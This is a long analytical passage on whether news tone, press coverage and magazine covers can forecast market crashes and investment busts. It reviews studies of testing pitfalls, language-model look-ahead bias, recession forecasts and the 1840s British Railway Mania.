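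A correct warning can also be expensive to follow. In the 21 crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, prices peaked an average of six months after the run-up first met their definition, and rose another 30% in that time. One German sector met the definition in March 1998, 23 months before its peak, and then gained another 107%, so prices would have had to fall by 52% from the peak to return to their level at the signal. Two years after the signal, the sector was still 81% above that level. The signal counts as a hit because a crash followed by the paper's definition, but an investor who sold in March 1998 would have missed an 81% gain over those two years.

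Selling after every signal would not have helped on average, because the average return across all 40 industries over the next two years was about zero, roughly the same as the market's. The industries that crashed lost an average of 42%, and the others gained an average of 46%.

The cost is different for an organisation that wants to protect its income, for example by delaying hiring. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a quarter and would save $10 million in a bust. After the 17% warning above, the expected saving over the next quarter is $1.7 million, so the precaution is worth taking. If the bust comes two years later, the organisation will have spent $8 million to save $10 million. If it gives up after 18 months, it will have spent $6 million and saved nothing. Precautions that cost little to maintain are much easier to justify after an early warning, and it helps to decide in advance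 when to stop.

### Common testing errors

The most serious limit on any test is the small number of independent busts. Greenwood and colleagues' 21 crashes fall into only about eight periods. Five of the crashes, including those in computer hardware, software and electronic equipment, followed run-ups that met the definition in 1999 or 2000, and all five were part of the same market collapse. The problem is harder to see in monthly data. In 65 of the months that Goetzmann and colleagues studied, the US market had doubled over the previous three years, and full reversals followed ten of those months. But a single event such as the crash of October 1929 appears in many overlapping periods, so the ten reversals may reflect only one or two episodes. Goetzmann and colleagues would treat precise odds calculated from such counts as "anecdote, not evidence".

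The sample is smaller still for technology booms that ended in a collapse of investment. An index with a true hit rate of only 50% would have a one-in-eight chance of warning before all three busts in a test, so a perfect record on three busts does not rule out quite a poor indicator.

Small samples also make it easy to find a rule that fits the past. A researcher who already knows when the busts happened can try different keywords, smoothing periods and warning levels until the index rises at the right times. If someone tries 20 unrelated rules that can't forecast anything, and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing keywords to match human readers' judgments, not to predict the economy. Sarkar and Wells took their thresholds from simulated prices, which is also good practice.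 Their argument that the dates for Nvidia are plausible because they match the company's earnings news is weaker, because Nvidia is in the news so often that almost any date would be close to some announcement.

Another error comes from cross-validation, a standard test of machine-learning models in which the researcher divides the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. If the researcher shuffles the months before dividing them, the test is much too easy. Suppose the model predicts whether a crash will come within two years. The two-year periods after June 1999 and July 1999 have 23 months in common, so they nearly always have the same answer, and the news in the two months is similar as well. A model trained on July can therefore get June right without having learned anything general about busts. A proper test moves forward in time, for example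 by training the model on data up to the end of 1995 and forecasting from 1998. The gap is necessary because nobody could be sure until the end of 1997 whether a crash would come within two years of December 1995. The same problem can affect the machine-learning forecasts of bubbles from news that a later section examines.

### Language models and look-ahead bias

Ordering the data correctly can't remove the look-ahead bias a language model gets from training on later events. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* explains that recall of those events and real economic reasoning look the same in a historical test. Hiding company names removes only some of the clues.

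*DatedGPT* (2026) measures this bias in forecasts of share returns by comparing language models trained only on text from before a given date with versions also trained on later text. For one model, access to later text raised the average return of a portfolio based on its forecasts from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent). For another, the return rose from 5.9 to 9.7, and a third showed no such pattern. The bias could well be larger for famous crashes, because so many people have written about them.

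There are ways to check for the problem. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026), the researcher used four:

- Testing whether the model could recall when economic data came out.
- Comparing GPT-3.5 with the later GPT-4o over months that only GPT-4o's training data covered. If the newer model does better only in those months, memory is a likely reason.
- Testing whether the model had memorised how economic data and later currency returns were related.
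- Building a portfolio from the returns that the model could recall, and checking whether its forecasts added anything to that.

The cleanest solution is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. This works tolerably for daily share prices, though the test period is usually short. It hardly works for busts, because there may not have been a single completed bust since a recent model's training data ended. The remaining option is to use a model trained only on old text. In *Crash Narratives*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2022) measured how closely articles in *The Wall Street Journal* resembled the paper's coverage just after the crashes of 1929 and 1987. They used a small language model that relied on articles published before the period they studied, and as a check they retrained it each year on earlier articles only. Stories that resembled the old crash coverage helped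 to predict how volatile the market would be, but not whether it would rise or fall. A test that counted volatility as the event would have scored this measure as a success, which is another reason to define the event before scoring the forecasts.

### Comparison with simple rivals

A news index is useful only if it improves on information that is easier to get and check. The most obvious alternative is the past rise in prices, which anyone can calculate from a price table. In Greenwood and colleagues' US data, the chance of a crash within two years was 20% after a rise of 50%, 53% after a rise of 100%, and 80% after a rise of 150%, though only 15 run-ups were that large. Given a base rate of 14%, a doubling in price has a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is better than that of the imaginary news index above.

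Goetzmann and colleagues are more sceptical of past returns as a warning. They extended the industry data to 2024 and added a second set that starts in 1871. In both, prices were on average flat after a boom. They agree that crashes are more common after industry booms, but find that further large gains are too, and conclude that a boom is mostly a sign that an industry is volatile. Greenwood and colleagues had found that a run-up raised the chance of a crash at any given level of volatility. They also found that the chance of another boom did not rise. The dispute matters more to an investor, who could gain from a second boom, than to someone who only needs to know the chance of a crash.

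Other rival predictors are nearly as simple. Greenwood and colleagues found that run-ups were more likely to end in a crash if volatility was rising, if the price rise was accelerating, if young companies' shares were outpacing those of older ones, and if many companies were issuing new shares. In March 1999, 48% of US software companies had gone public or issued a substantial amount of new stock in the previous year. A rising price-to-earnings ratio across the whole market also helped to predict crashes. At least five of the characteristics they tried still helped to predict returns after a correction for the number tried. Heavy trading, which historians often mention as a sign of a bubble, did not help because it was just as typical of the run-ups that didn't crash. Talk of a bubble in the press may also be just as common in run-ups that don't crash.

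A fair comparison for a funding contraction should also include credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay over safe ones. Spreads are available daily and come directly from the lenders whose decisions matter. If spreads widen before journalists write about nervous lenders, a count of those articles adds little.

The right test is therefore to forecast busts with the rival predictors alone, add the news index, and see whether the forecasts improve on data that neither model has used. Suppose an industry's shares have doubled, so the chance of a crash is already 53%. If the news index has a likelihood ratio of 4 among industries whose shares have doubled, a warning raises the chance to 82%. If the press writes more about bubbles only because prices have doubled, the ratio within that group is 1, and a warning leaves the chance at 53%.

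## What news tone has predicted in ordinary markets

Most tests of news indices concern ordinary trading days and recessions, because researchers have data on thousands of trading days but only a handful of busts. In these tests, news tone has helped forecast small price changes over a few days, the size of market swings and, with many false alarms, recessions. There is much less evidence that it can predict when a boom of several years will end.

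### Share prices over the next few days

Tetlock tested whether pessimism in *The Wall Street Journal*'s market column helped to forecast the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, on nearly 4,000 trading days between 1984 and 1999. He controlled for the previous five days' returns and trading volume, recent volatility and the day of the week, to exclude patterns that traders could already see in the market. When pessimism rose by one standard deviation, the Dow's return the next day was 8.1 basis points lower (0.081%, or about $8 on a $10,000 investment). The Dow regained 6.8 of those basis points over the following four days.

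If the column had contained new information about companies' profits, prices should have stayed lower. Because they recovered, Tetlock concludes that pessimistic columns coincided with a passing mood, in which nervous investors sold to others who would buy only at a slightly lower price.

The effect would have been hard to profit from. A strategy of buying the Dow after columns with few negative words, and betting against it after columns with many, would have earned 7.3% a year before costs. But the strategy required trading on about two days in three for an average gain of 4.4 basis points, and Tetlock notes that the cost of each trade might exceed that. Most of the evidence comes from 1992 to 1999, and the link was much weaker in the eight years before.

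García (2012), in *Sentiment during recessions*, repeated the test using two financial columns in *The New York Times* from 1905 to 2005 and Loughran and McDonald's word lists. Over more than 27,000 trading days, a rise of one standard deviation in pessimism lowered the Dow's return the next day by 5.5 basis points, and more than half of the effect disappeared over the next four days. The effect was 12 basis points in recessions but only 3.5 in expansions. Part of the gap exists because share prices swing more in recessions, but after adjusting for volatility, the effect of negative words was still almost three times as large. García's explanation is that anxious people are more easily influenced by what they read.

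This is a problem for anyone using a tone index during a boom, since most of a boom takes place in an expansion. In García's expansions, the Dow's daily return had a standard deviation of 94 basis points, so an effect of 3.5 basis points would be too small to notice on any single day. A trader also couldn't simply have waited for a recession and then followed the index, because García used official recession dates, which economists mostly set long afterwards.

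Both papers mention famous crashes only in passing. Tetlock notes that pessimism seems to have been abnormally high before the October 1987 crash, whereas García cites a 1980 study that found no warning signs in the press before the 1929 crash.

### Returns over the next month

In the 2021 version of their study of *Wall Street Journal* themes, Bybee and colleagues reported that attention to the themes explained 25% of US stock market returns. This figure comes from comparing returns with news from the same period, so it isn't a forecasting result. In a month when shares plunge, the newspaper publishes more articles about the plunge, and its themes would "explain" the fall even if no journalist had seen it coming.

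The version Bybee and colleagues published in 2024 reports that the themes can also forecast market returns. According to *Textual Analysis*, a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, this version used a topic model that processes the articles in date order, so the forecasts don't depend on later text.

Adämmer and Schüssler (2019), in *Forecasting the Equity Premium*, give an idea of how large the gain from such forecasts can be. They extracted topics from more than 700,000 articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and used them to forecast how much US shares would return each month, over and above a safe investment. For 1999 to 2018, they compared their forecasts with a simple rival that always predicts the average of past returns. The usual measure for this comparison is

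out-of-sample R² = 1 − (squared errors of the news forecasts) / (squared errors of the historical average)

A value of zero means that the news forecasts were no better than the historical average, and a negative value means that they were worse. Adämmer and Schüssler obtained 6.52%, which is a large gain for monthly return forecasts. If the historical average typically missed the actual return by 4.5 percentage points, the news forecasts would typically miss by about 4.35. An investor who adjusts a portfolio every month for 20 years might profit from that improvement, but it is far too small to show whether next year will bring a crash. The method also chooses among many topics as conditions change, and geopolitical news proved especially valuable, so its success is little evidence that counting one phrase, such as "AI bubble", would work.

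### Market swings and the fear of a crash

In *Crash Narratives*, Goetzmann and colleagues scored 189,921 *Wall Street Journal* stock market articles from 1987 to 2020 by how closely they resembled coverage of the 1987 crash. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply, tended to be higher after days with more crash-like articles, even allowing for returns, trading and volatility over the previous five days. The effect usually faded quickly, but it was larger and lasted longer when volatility was already high. Share prices did not reliably fall after such days.

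News should forecast volatility better than returns. Investors who expect a fall sell at once, but those who expect large moves in an unknown direction have no equally obvious reason to sell. Volatility is also easier to predict because turbulent days tend to cluster.

Crash stories also seem to make people more afraid of a crash. Web searches for "stock market crash" rose the day after such stories appeared, especially when people were already searching for market news. Goetzmann and colleagues then used a long-running survey in which investors estimate the probability of a crash. When the public was paying close attention to the market, individual investors gave higher estimates the day after crash-like coverage, while institutional investors did not. Both groups faced the same market, so the difference suggests that the stories had an effect beyond that of market conditions.

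In a January 2025 discussion of the paper by Goetzmann and colleagues, the economist Aditya Chaudhry objected that journalists choose to recall old crashes when markets already look dangerous, and that the paper's adjustments may not fully remove the influence of those conditions. Chaudhry also wanted people to read a sample of about 500 articles to check whether the program recognised crash stories correctly.

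Goetzmann and colleagues measured how closely the newspaper resembled Grimm's fairy tales, and this measure had a monthly correlation of 0.83 with their crash measure. They take this as evidence that the crash measure captures storytelling and not just bad economic news. But the correlation also means the crash measure can rise when journalists tell more stories of any kind. The crash measure diverged from market indicators in 2003–2006 and 2013–2019, both unusually calm periods, perhaps because the press was reporting experts' worries about hidden risks. Anyone who sold shares because of those worries in 2003 or 2013 would have waited years for a crash.

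Investors also greatly overestimate the chance of a crash, on average. Between 1989 and 2015, the same survey asked them how likely a crash like those of October 1929 or October 1987 was within six months. The median answer was 10%, while the historical figure for 1929 to 1988 was 1.7%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead*. A 10% chance every six months would mean such a crash about once every five years.

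The historical figure is uncertain because it is based on only two crashes in 60 years, or 120 half-years. But even the top of its 95% confidence interval, which is about 0.2% to 6%, is below 10%. Professionals were not much better calibrated. In the survey data used for *Crash Narratives*, individual investors' estimates averaged 14 percentage points above the probabilities implied by option prices, and institutional investors' averaged 12 points above.

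The research behind the NBER summary found that investors judged the chance of a crash partly from recent market performance, and that the financial press was more likely to report falls than rises. The *Economist* articles in Grotteria and colleagues' study were biased in the same direction. A survey in which investors put the chance of a crash at 10% is therefore ordinary and no cause for alarm. Such a survey can be informative only if the answers move well away from their usual level, and even then the change may follow a recent fall in prices.

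### Recessions

The simplest news signal of a recession is a count of articles that contain the word, which *The Economist* popularised as its "R-word index". The recession theme in Bybee and colleagues' topic model is a more refined version. Macro Hive's *Unlocking Textual Data Through Machine Learning Methods* summarises the results in the 2021 paper. After an unexpected jump in attention to the recession theme:

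- Industrial production was 1.99% lower after 17 months.
- Employment was 0.92% lower after 20 months.
- Share prices were 7% lower after two years.

The theme was also a better guide to future output than the stock market. Of all the findings in these studies, the fall in share prices over two years comes closest to a forecast of a long reversal. However, the data run from 1984 to 2017, when the United States had only three recessions, and the deep one of 2007–2009 probably has a large influence on the averages. The researchers also estimated these effects from the whole period, so the estimates describe what usually followed such news and don't show how well anyone could have forecast it. Attention to a recession can also be high long after it starts. At the end of 2008, a year after the recession began, the theme accounted for more than 1.6% of the newspaper's coverage.

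Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026) ran a stricter test at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* For each month from August 1999, they estimated the probability of a US recession within the next six months, using only the economic statistics that forecasters had at the time. One model used over 100 conventional series, such as output, employment, interest rates and share prices. The other used nine series that measure opinion. Six came from a survey of households and three from text: Baker and colleagues' policy uncertainty index, Shapiro and colleagues' news sentiment index, and a tone index of the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's report on what it hears from businesses around the country.

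A probability of 25% or more counted as a warning. The first two rows below come from the paper, and the others follow from them:

| | Conventional data | Surveys and text |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the 43 months with a recession ahead | 17 (40%) | 23 (53%) |
| Warnings in the 273 other months | 17 (6%) | 64 (23%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Chance of a recession after a warning | 50% | 26% |

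A recession followed within six months in 14% of all the months, so one was nearly twice as likely as usual after a warning from surveys and text. Still, about three out of four warnings were wrong. But the comparison depends on the probability required for a warning. When Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues set it at 50%, the surveys and text caught more of the months before recessions, and a larger share of their warnings were right.

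The false alarms came when people were worried about something other than an approaching US recession. The model based on surveys and text put the probability of recession at 70% in March 2003, around the start of the Iraq War, and at more than 60% in late 2011, during the European debt crisis. In July 2022, with inflation high, it gave 61%. No recession followed within six months of any of these dates. But its estimate did rise before the 2001 recession, which the conventional data largely failed to signal. Neither model predicted the pandemic recession of 2020.

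A third model combined all the data and was often better than either of the others. In July 2022 it gave a 13% chance of a recession, because the conventional data showed little sign of trouble. In September 2007, a few months before the recession of 2007–2009, it gave 88%, while the separate models gave 21% and 25%. These results are a good reason to check other evidence, such as orders, borrowing costs and employment, when news coverage turns gloomy.

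News text deserves only part of the credit for these results. To find out which series mattered, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues removed them one source at a time and scored how well each version ranked the months before recessions above the other months. Higher scores are better, and a perfect ranking would score 1:

| Data in the model | Six months ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional only | 0.478 | 0.315 |
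| Conventional and surveys | 0.543 | 0.329 |
| Conventional and text | 0.461 | 0.411 |
| All three | 0.559 | 0.382 |

In the six-month forecasts, nearly all of the improvement came from the household survey, and adding text alone made the forecasts slightly worse. In the twelve-month forecasts, the text helped and the survey added little. The twelve-month result fits the long delays that Bybee and colleagues found, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants a year's notice. But the test covers only three recessions, one of which no economic forecaster could have predicted from the news a year ahead. Researchers also built the text indices years after many of the articles appeared, so a forecaster in 1999 could not have used the indices.

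### Magazine covers

Some investors treat magazine covers as a contrary signal. They reason that a general magazine puts a market trend on its cover only when nearly everyone has heard of it, so most people who were going to buy or sell have already done so. The standard examples are *BusinessWeek*'s "The Death of Equities" in 1979, when US shares were cheap, and *The Economist*'s "Drowning in Oil" in 1999, when the oil price was about to recover. These examples prove little by themselves, because people remember the covers that turned out wrong and forget the rest.

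Arnold, Earl and North (2007), in *Are Cover Stories Effective Contrarian Indicators?*, avoided this problem by collecting every cover story about a single company in *Business Week*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* over 20 years, from 1983 to 2002. They had enough share price data for 549 of the 593 stories. They graded each headline from very positive to very negative and compared the company's shares with the market for 500 trading days, about two years, on either side of publication. These are the average differences from the market, in percentage points:

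| Cover | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +79.6 | +12.9 |
| Negative | −23.2 | +8.2 |

Companies with positive covers did better than the market afterwards on average, when they should have done worse if covers were a contrary signal. A few big winners seem to account for this, because a test that gives less weight to extreme results showed no clear difference. The gain after negative covers was small enough to be chance. When Arnold and colleagues compared each company with another of similar size in the same industry, they again found no reliable reversal.

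A cover therefore tended to mark the end of an extreme run, as would be expected even if covers had no predictive power. Editors choose companies whose shares have soared or collapsed, and few shares keep rising or falling that fast for another two years. An end to spectacular gains is also much milder than a bust. The study's main weakness is that the researchers graded the headlines themselves. It also covers individual companies, which may behave differently from a whole sector such as AI.

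Two analysts at Citigroup found a stronger result for whole markets in 2016. They picked 44 *Economist* covers from 1998 to 2016 that seemed optimistic or pessimistic about a market. Buying after a pessimistic cover returned 18% over the next year, and betting against the market after an optimistic one returned 7.5%, according to MoneyWeek's *The Economist*. Doing the opposite of what the cover implied was right 68% of the time, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *The Front Cover Curse*.

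The analysts had to decide which covers counted and which asset each one was about, and both choices can affect the result. They looked for covers with an "emotional or hyperbolic" view of a market, and a cover is more likely to look hyperbolic to someone who knows it turned out to be wrong. They also treated a cover against Scottish independence as a pessimistic view of British shares, which MoneyWeek called a stretch.

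Brent Donnelly, one of the two analysts, repeated the study in *The Magazine Cover Jinx* (Advisor Perspectives, November 2024). He used about 60 covers of *The Economist* and *Time* since 1997, left out individual companies and ambiguous covers, and published the full list so others could check it. Betting against the cover was right about 65% of the time after one year. This is a useful update but only partly a new test, because most of the period overlaps with the original study and the same person made many of the choices.

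Part of the 65% also comes from markets usually rising. Donnelly counted 39 pessimistic covers and 23 optimistic ones. If prices rise in 70% of years regardless of the cover, betting against every cover would be right 39 × 0.7 + 23 × 0.3 ≈ 34 times out of 62, or 55% of the time. A 65% rate is about 40 successes, and the six extra could easily be luck, especially since several covers concern the same market at about the same time.

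Donnelly's best counterargument is that optimistic covers preceded losses even though most of the assets rose strongly over the whole period. Betting against those covers gained about 9% on average, according to figures in Dr Wealth's *The Magazine Cover Indicator*. This result is harder to explain by rising markets, but it depends on only 23 covers and on which asset Donnelly matched to each. For example, when *The Economist* called the US economy "the envy of the world" in October 2024, Donnelly chose to bet on a rise in US government bonds. A bet against the dollar or US shares might have given a different result.

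Three covers from 1999 that warned about the boom in technology shares matter most for AI. They were right in the end, but after all three had appeared, the Nasdaq doubled between September 1999 and its peak in March 2000. Advisor Perspectives quotes the one-year record as the main result, and over one year these warnings look wrong. An investor who heeded them and bet against technology shares could have run out of money before the crash.

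## The railway boom of the 1840s

The Railway Mania, Britain's investment boom of the mid-1840s, is a much better test of news-based forecasts than a few dozen magazine covers. Most investors relied on newspapers alone for information, and researchers have compared eight years of the railway press with weekly share prices. Annual figures for construction spending also survive, so researchers can measure the gap between the reversal in share prices and the reversal in spending.

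### Share prices turned two years before construction

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament to buy land from unwilling owners. Promoters therefore advertised a scheme, took small deposits from subscribers and submitted their plans to Parliament. If Parliament approved the line, the company demanded the rest of the money in instalments, known as calls, as building went on. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures:

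| Year | Miles of railway approved | Railway investment (£ million) | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | Begin to rise |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | Rising |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | Peak in July, crash in October |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | Falling |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | Falling |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | Falling |
| 1849 | not given | 24.8 | Lowest point in October |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | Recovering |

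An index of established railway companies fell slowly, losing 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Odlyzko estimates that shares were perhaps 10–15% below their summer peak in late November 1845, a month after the crash began.

Railway investment peaked in 1847, at about 7% of Britain's national income. Because the figures are annual, the peak could have come anywhere from 18 to 29 months after the peak in share prices. Spending first fell in 1848, by 25%, which exceeds the 20% threshold suggested earlier for a capex reversal. By then share prices had been falling for about two and a half years. Of the money invested in railways from 1844 to 1850, 89% was invested after 1845, when the crash had already begun.

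A smaller railway boom in the 1830s followed the same pattern. Shares crashed in 1837, but investment rose from £6.0 million that year to a peak of £11.0 million in 1839.

Building continued after 1845 partly because of the approval process. Promoters submitted about 800 schemes by the November 30, 1845 deadline for the next session of Parliament. Parliament therefore approved more miles in 1846 than in any other year. Work usually began about a year after approval and took several years, and companies preferred to finish a line once they had spent heavily on it. Many shareholders also believed that the calls on their shares were depressing prices, and that prices would recover when building stopped.

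In 1846, the miles of railway approved in new Acts of Parliament would have been a better guide to future construction than newspaper opinion. Approvals peaked a year before spending and fell by 70% in 1847, while spending was still rising.

### Did the press move share prices?

Campbell and colleagues collected prices for 591 railway shares, issued by 332 companies, over the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. They also digitised every page of the *Railway Times*, the best-selling railway weekly, and the front page and railway section of *The Economist*.

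The researchers used software to score the tone of these articles by counting positive words from a list of 406. Because a word count can't distinguish a report on last week's prices from a prediction about next year's, they also read the articles from October 1843 to October 1847 themselves. They gave each column a score of +1, 0 or −1, with separate scores for reports of past events and for forecasts.

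They then tested whether each week's return on railway shares depended on the tone of the press in the four weeks before. For the software scores, the equation was

R(t) = a + the sum over k = 1 to 4 of [b(k) × R(t − k) + c(k) × M(t − k) + d(k) × W(t − k) + e(k) × T(t − k)]

R is the return on railway shares in a given week, M the return on 22 large companies in other industries, W the number of words published and T the tone. If the four e terms are jointly different from zero, tone helps to forecast returns after allowing for earlier price changes. Putting tone on the left-hand side instead tests whether returns help to forecast tone.

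The table gives the results for the *Railway Times* as p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link, so a small p-value is evidence of a link.

| Measure of the *Railway Times* | Do railway returns forecast it? | Does it forecast railway returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, scored by software | 0.006 | 0.57 |
| Reports of past events, scored by hand | 0.22 | 0.09 |
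| Forecasts, scored by hand | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The only strong result is that the paper's tone followed share prices, becoming more positive after railway shares rose and less positive after they fell. The hand scores show the same pattern much less clearly, perhaps because they cover only half as many weeks.

There is weak evidence that positive reports of past events came before higher returns. The number of words in the newspaper also helped forecast returns, with a p-value of 0.04. Campbell and colleagues think investors were responding to facts the newspaper printed, such as company accounts and decisions in Parliament. Another possible reason is that many railway shares seldom traded. In 56% of weekly observations, a share had no recorded trade, and the researchers assumed its price hadn't changed. If a share's price reacted to an event only when the share next traded, an earlier report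 of the event would seem to have predicted the move.

Optimistic forecasts had no such effect. Three of their four weekly coefficients were negative, so optimism tended, if anything, to come before lower returns. The *Railway Times* had more reason than any other paper to promote shares, because railway companies paid it an estimated £14,000 a week for advertisements. But its editorials did not stop prices from falling in the autumn of 1845, when the paper blamed the crash on brokers and on *The Times*.

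Campbell and colleagues also tested whether hostile editorials in *The Times* and *The Economist* had caused the crash, as contemporaries alleged. They found 41 editorials about railways in *The Times*, which appeared in 39 different weeks, and 16 in *The Economist*. In the week after publication, railway shares rose by an average of 0.38% for each paper, though neither rise is clearly different from zero. For *The Times*, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.1% to a rise of 0.9%, so its editorials can't have caused large falls on average. Shares had usually been rising for several weeks before an editorial, which suggests that editors criticised the boom when it was most visible.

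The average covers editorials on many subjects, including railway audits and the government's railway department, so an especially alarming one could still have done damage. The most likely candidates are those of October 1845, just before the crash, but they mostly repeated arguments that the same papers had been making for months while prices rose. The new factors by October were the failed harvest and the large number of new lines that promoters had announced, many of which would compete with existing ones.

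The researchers also tested whether attention alone raised share prices. Each month they sorted companies by how often the two papers mentioned them. In the following month, companies with no coverage returned 3.1 percentage points less than those with heavy coverage. However, the heavily covered companies were mostly large, and the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for size and other standard risk factors.

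These tests are good evidence that the established press neither inflated railway shares nor brought them down. They are weaker evidence about forecasting. The equations cover only the previous four weeks, so a tone index that gave six months' notice of the crash would have failed the tests.

### Would an index have raised the alarm?

In the same data, an average of 11.6% of the words in *Railway Times* editorials in 1845 were positive (excluding pronouns, articles and similar words), compared with 10.9% for 1843–1850. The weekly standard deviation was 1.4 percentage points, so by this rough measure 1845 was only half a standard deviation above average, too small a gap to serve as a warning. Tone was just as positive in 1850, when shares were recovering from their lowest point, so a rule of selling at that level would have been right in 1845 but wrong in 1850.

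A news count would have been no better at forecasting share prices. *The Economist*'s railway section averaged about 3,100 words a week in 1845, 7,000 in 1846 and 3,200 in 1847. It was longest in 1846, the year after share prices peaked and the year before construction did. The increase mostly reflects the launch of a railway supplement in October 1845, although it might have looked like a successful forecast of construction.

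The most striking change in the railway press was the growth of advertising, most of which invited readers to subscribe to new companies. Its share of the *Railway Times* rose from 15% in 1843 to 32% in 1844 and 55% in 1845. The paper also grew, so the number of words of advertising rose more than sixfold in two years. This approximates the number of new shares coming to market, which Greenwood and colleagues found useful for predicting crashes in modern data. But advertising had already more than doubled by 1844, a year before the boom ended, and its sharpest jump came in the autumn of 1845, too late to give much warning.

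### Scoring the warnings

Individual journalists did better than any index would have done. On April 5, 1845, *The Economist* published an article arguing that railway building would drain the country's capital. Many shareholders had bought only to speculate, it continued, and would be unable to pay their calls, so the weaker companies would have to stop work. On July 1, *The Times* asked in an editorial where all the money for the new railways was to come from. These are the lead times, with the fall in construction counted from the start of 1848:

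| Warning | To the share price peak | To the October crash | To the fall in construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, April 5, 1845 | 3–4 months | 6½ months | 2¾ years |
| *The Times*, July 1, 1845 | Under a month | 3½ months | 2½ years |

Both warnings came early enough for shareholders to act on, but not so early that selling would have been ruinous. Shares ended the decade well below their 1843 level, so an investor who sold in April 1845 and stayed out missed a few months of gains and avoided a large loss. If a warning can come at most two years before a reversal, the two articles count as hits for share prices but as false alarms for capex.

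Both papers were right that money would run short. The Belfast researchers' website Railway Mania confirms that investors struggled to meet calls on their shares and companies abandoned many schemes. In the autumn of 1847 Britain had a severe financial crisis, which contemporaries blamed partly on railway spending. One report from the period estimated that railway companies would have spent about £64 million in 1847 if they could have raised capital normally. They actually spent £44 million. Odlyzko considers that the crisis had little effect on railway investment, but this is hard to reconcile with the 25% fall in his own figures for 1848.

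He argues more persuasively that the critics missed the main danger, that the finished lines would earn too little. James Wilson, who founded *The Economist* and wrote most of it, thought in October 1845 that almost any railway might eventually be profitable. In November, before most of the fall, he advised shareholders in established companies to hold on. An editorial in *The Times* in March 1846 described a possible railway system that would absorb £1,000 million over 30 years, or about £33 million a year. Companies spent almost exactly that much a year on average from 1846 to 1849, and it was enough to ruin many of their shareholders.

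Promoters typically expected a line to cost £20,000 a mile to build and to bring in £2,000 a mile each year. If running the trains took 40% of that revenue, the line would earn £1,200 a mile, or 6% of its construction cost. In practice, construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower than expected, and running costs took half of that revenue. A typical new line therefore earned about £650 a mile each year on £30,000, or 2.2%, when government bonds paid about 3%.

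Dionysius Lardner, a science writer, published a survey in October 1846 that pointed to this problem and put the cost of the new lines at £30,000 a mile. It was probably the most useful article about railways of the period, but investors ignored it. A news count would have given it the same weight as any other article.

Historians disagree about how much investors could have known. Campbell and colleagues see the crash as a sensible response to the poor harvest and the threat of competition. Share prices began to fall about 18 months before dividends did, as would be expected if investors were looking ahead. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out from published figures that the railways as a whole would disappoint, yet shares took three more years to reach their lowest point. If he is right, public information remained useful for a long time, but only to readers who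 did the calculations.

The two successful warnings also look better than they should because we are picking them out in hindsight. Other sceptics had predicted disaster in 1844, and by 1845 their failure had made later warnings less credible. *The Times* had also opposed the railway boom of the 1830s. Although shares crashed, the lines eventually opened and paid good dividends. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes that episode as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. As forecasts of a lasting reversal, the newspaper's warnings in the 1830s were a false alarm. Investors in 1845 remembered the 1830s, and many concluded that they should wait out a fall in railway shares.

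### Promoters who paid for coverage

The finding that the press did not inflate railway share prices is based on two established weeklies. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), Britain had more than two dozen railway periodicals in the autumn of 1845, two of them daily. Most closed as soon as the advertising stopped.

Some of the railway papers' coverage was for sale. In 1846 John Robertson, editor of the *Railway Record*, sued a promoter named Thomas Healy over an unpaid bill of £12.50 for a "puff", a favourable article that Healy had written about his own railway and the paper had printed as its own. Robertson's clerk testified as though such orders were routine. Yet the *Railway Record* had perhaps the best reputation of the railway papers, and Robertson had recently helped to expose a rival for taking money from promoters.

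In *Information bubbles*, a doctoral thesis at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Geisler Mesevage uses a new database of railway companies to estimate that fraudulent ones were much more common than historians had thought. He argues that these companies found investors with the help of new journals created to market railway shares. After the crash, the papers that had profited most from the boom lost readers to their competitors.

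This work and the tests by Campbell and colleagues can both be right. A puff for a new company could persuade readers to pay a deposit without affecting an index weighted toward large, established companies. Campbell and colleagues also didn't score the tone of advertisements, which filled more than half of the *Railway Times* in 1845. Their results therefore don't rule out that paid publicity drew money into bad schemes. But fraud probably explains only a small part of the losses. Odlyzko points out that construction costs stayed high after 1849, when shareholders had become vigilant and professional accountants were checking the books.

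Paid articles are a serious problem for anyone building an index, because they would make the tone of the press most favourable just when promoters had most to sell. Honest journalists can be carried away as well. Charles Mackay wrote *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, which is still the most famous book about bubbles. In *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) found that Mackay was one of the Mania's keenest supporters in his newspaper work.

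A study of a longer period suggests that the relation between press coverage and share prices changed during these years. Turner, Ye and Walker (2016), in *Media Coverage and Stock Returns on the London Stock Exchange, 1825-70*, searched *The Times* for articles about 580 listed companies. Before the mid-1840s, coverage made no difference to a company's share returns. Afterwards, companies covered in the newspaper had lower returns than those that were not, even after adjustment for risk.

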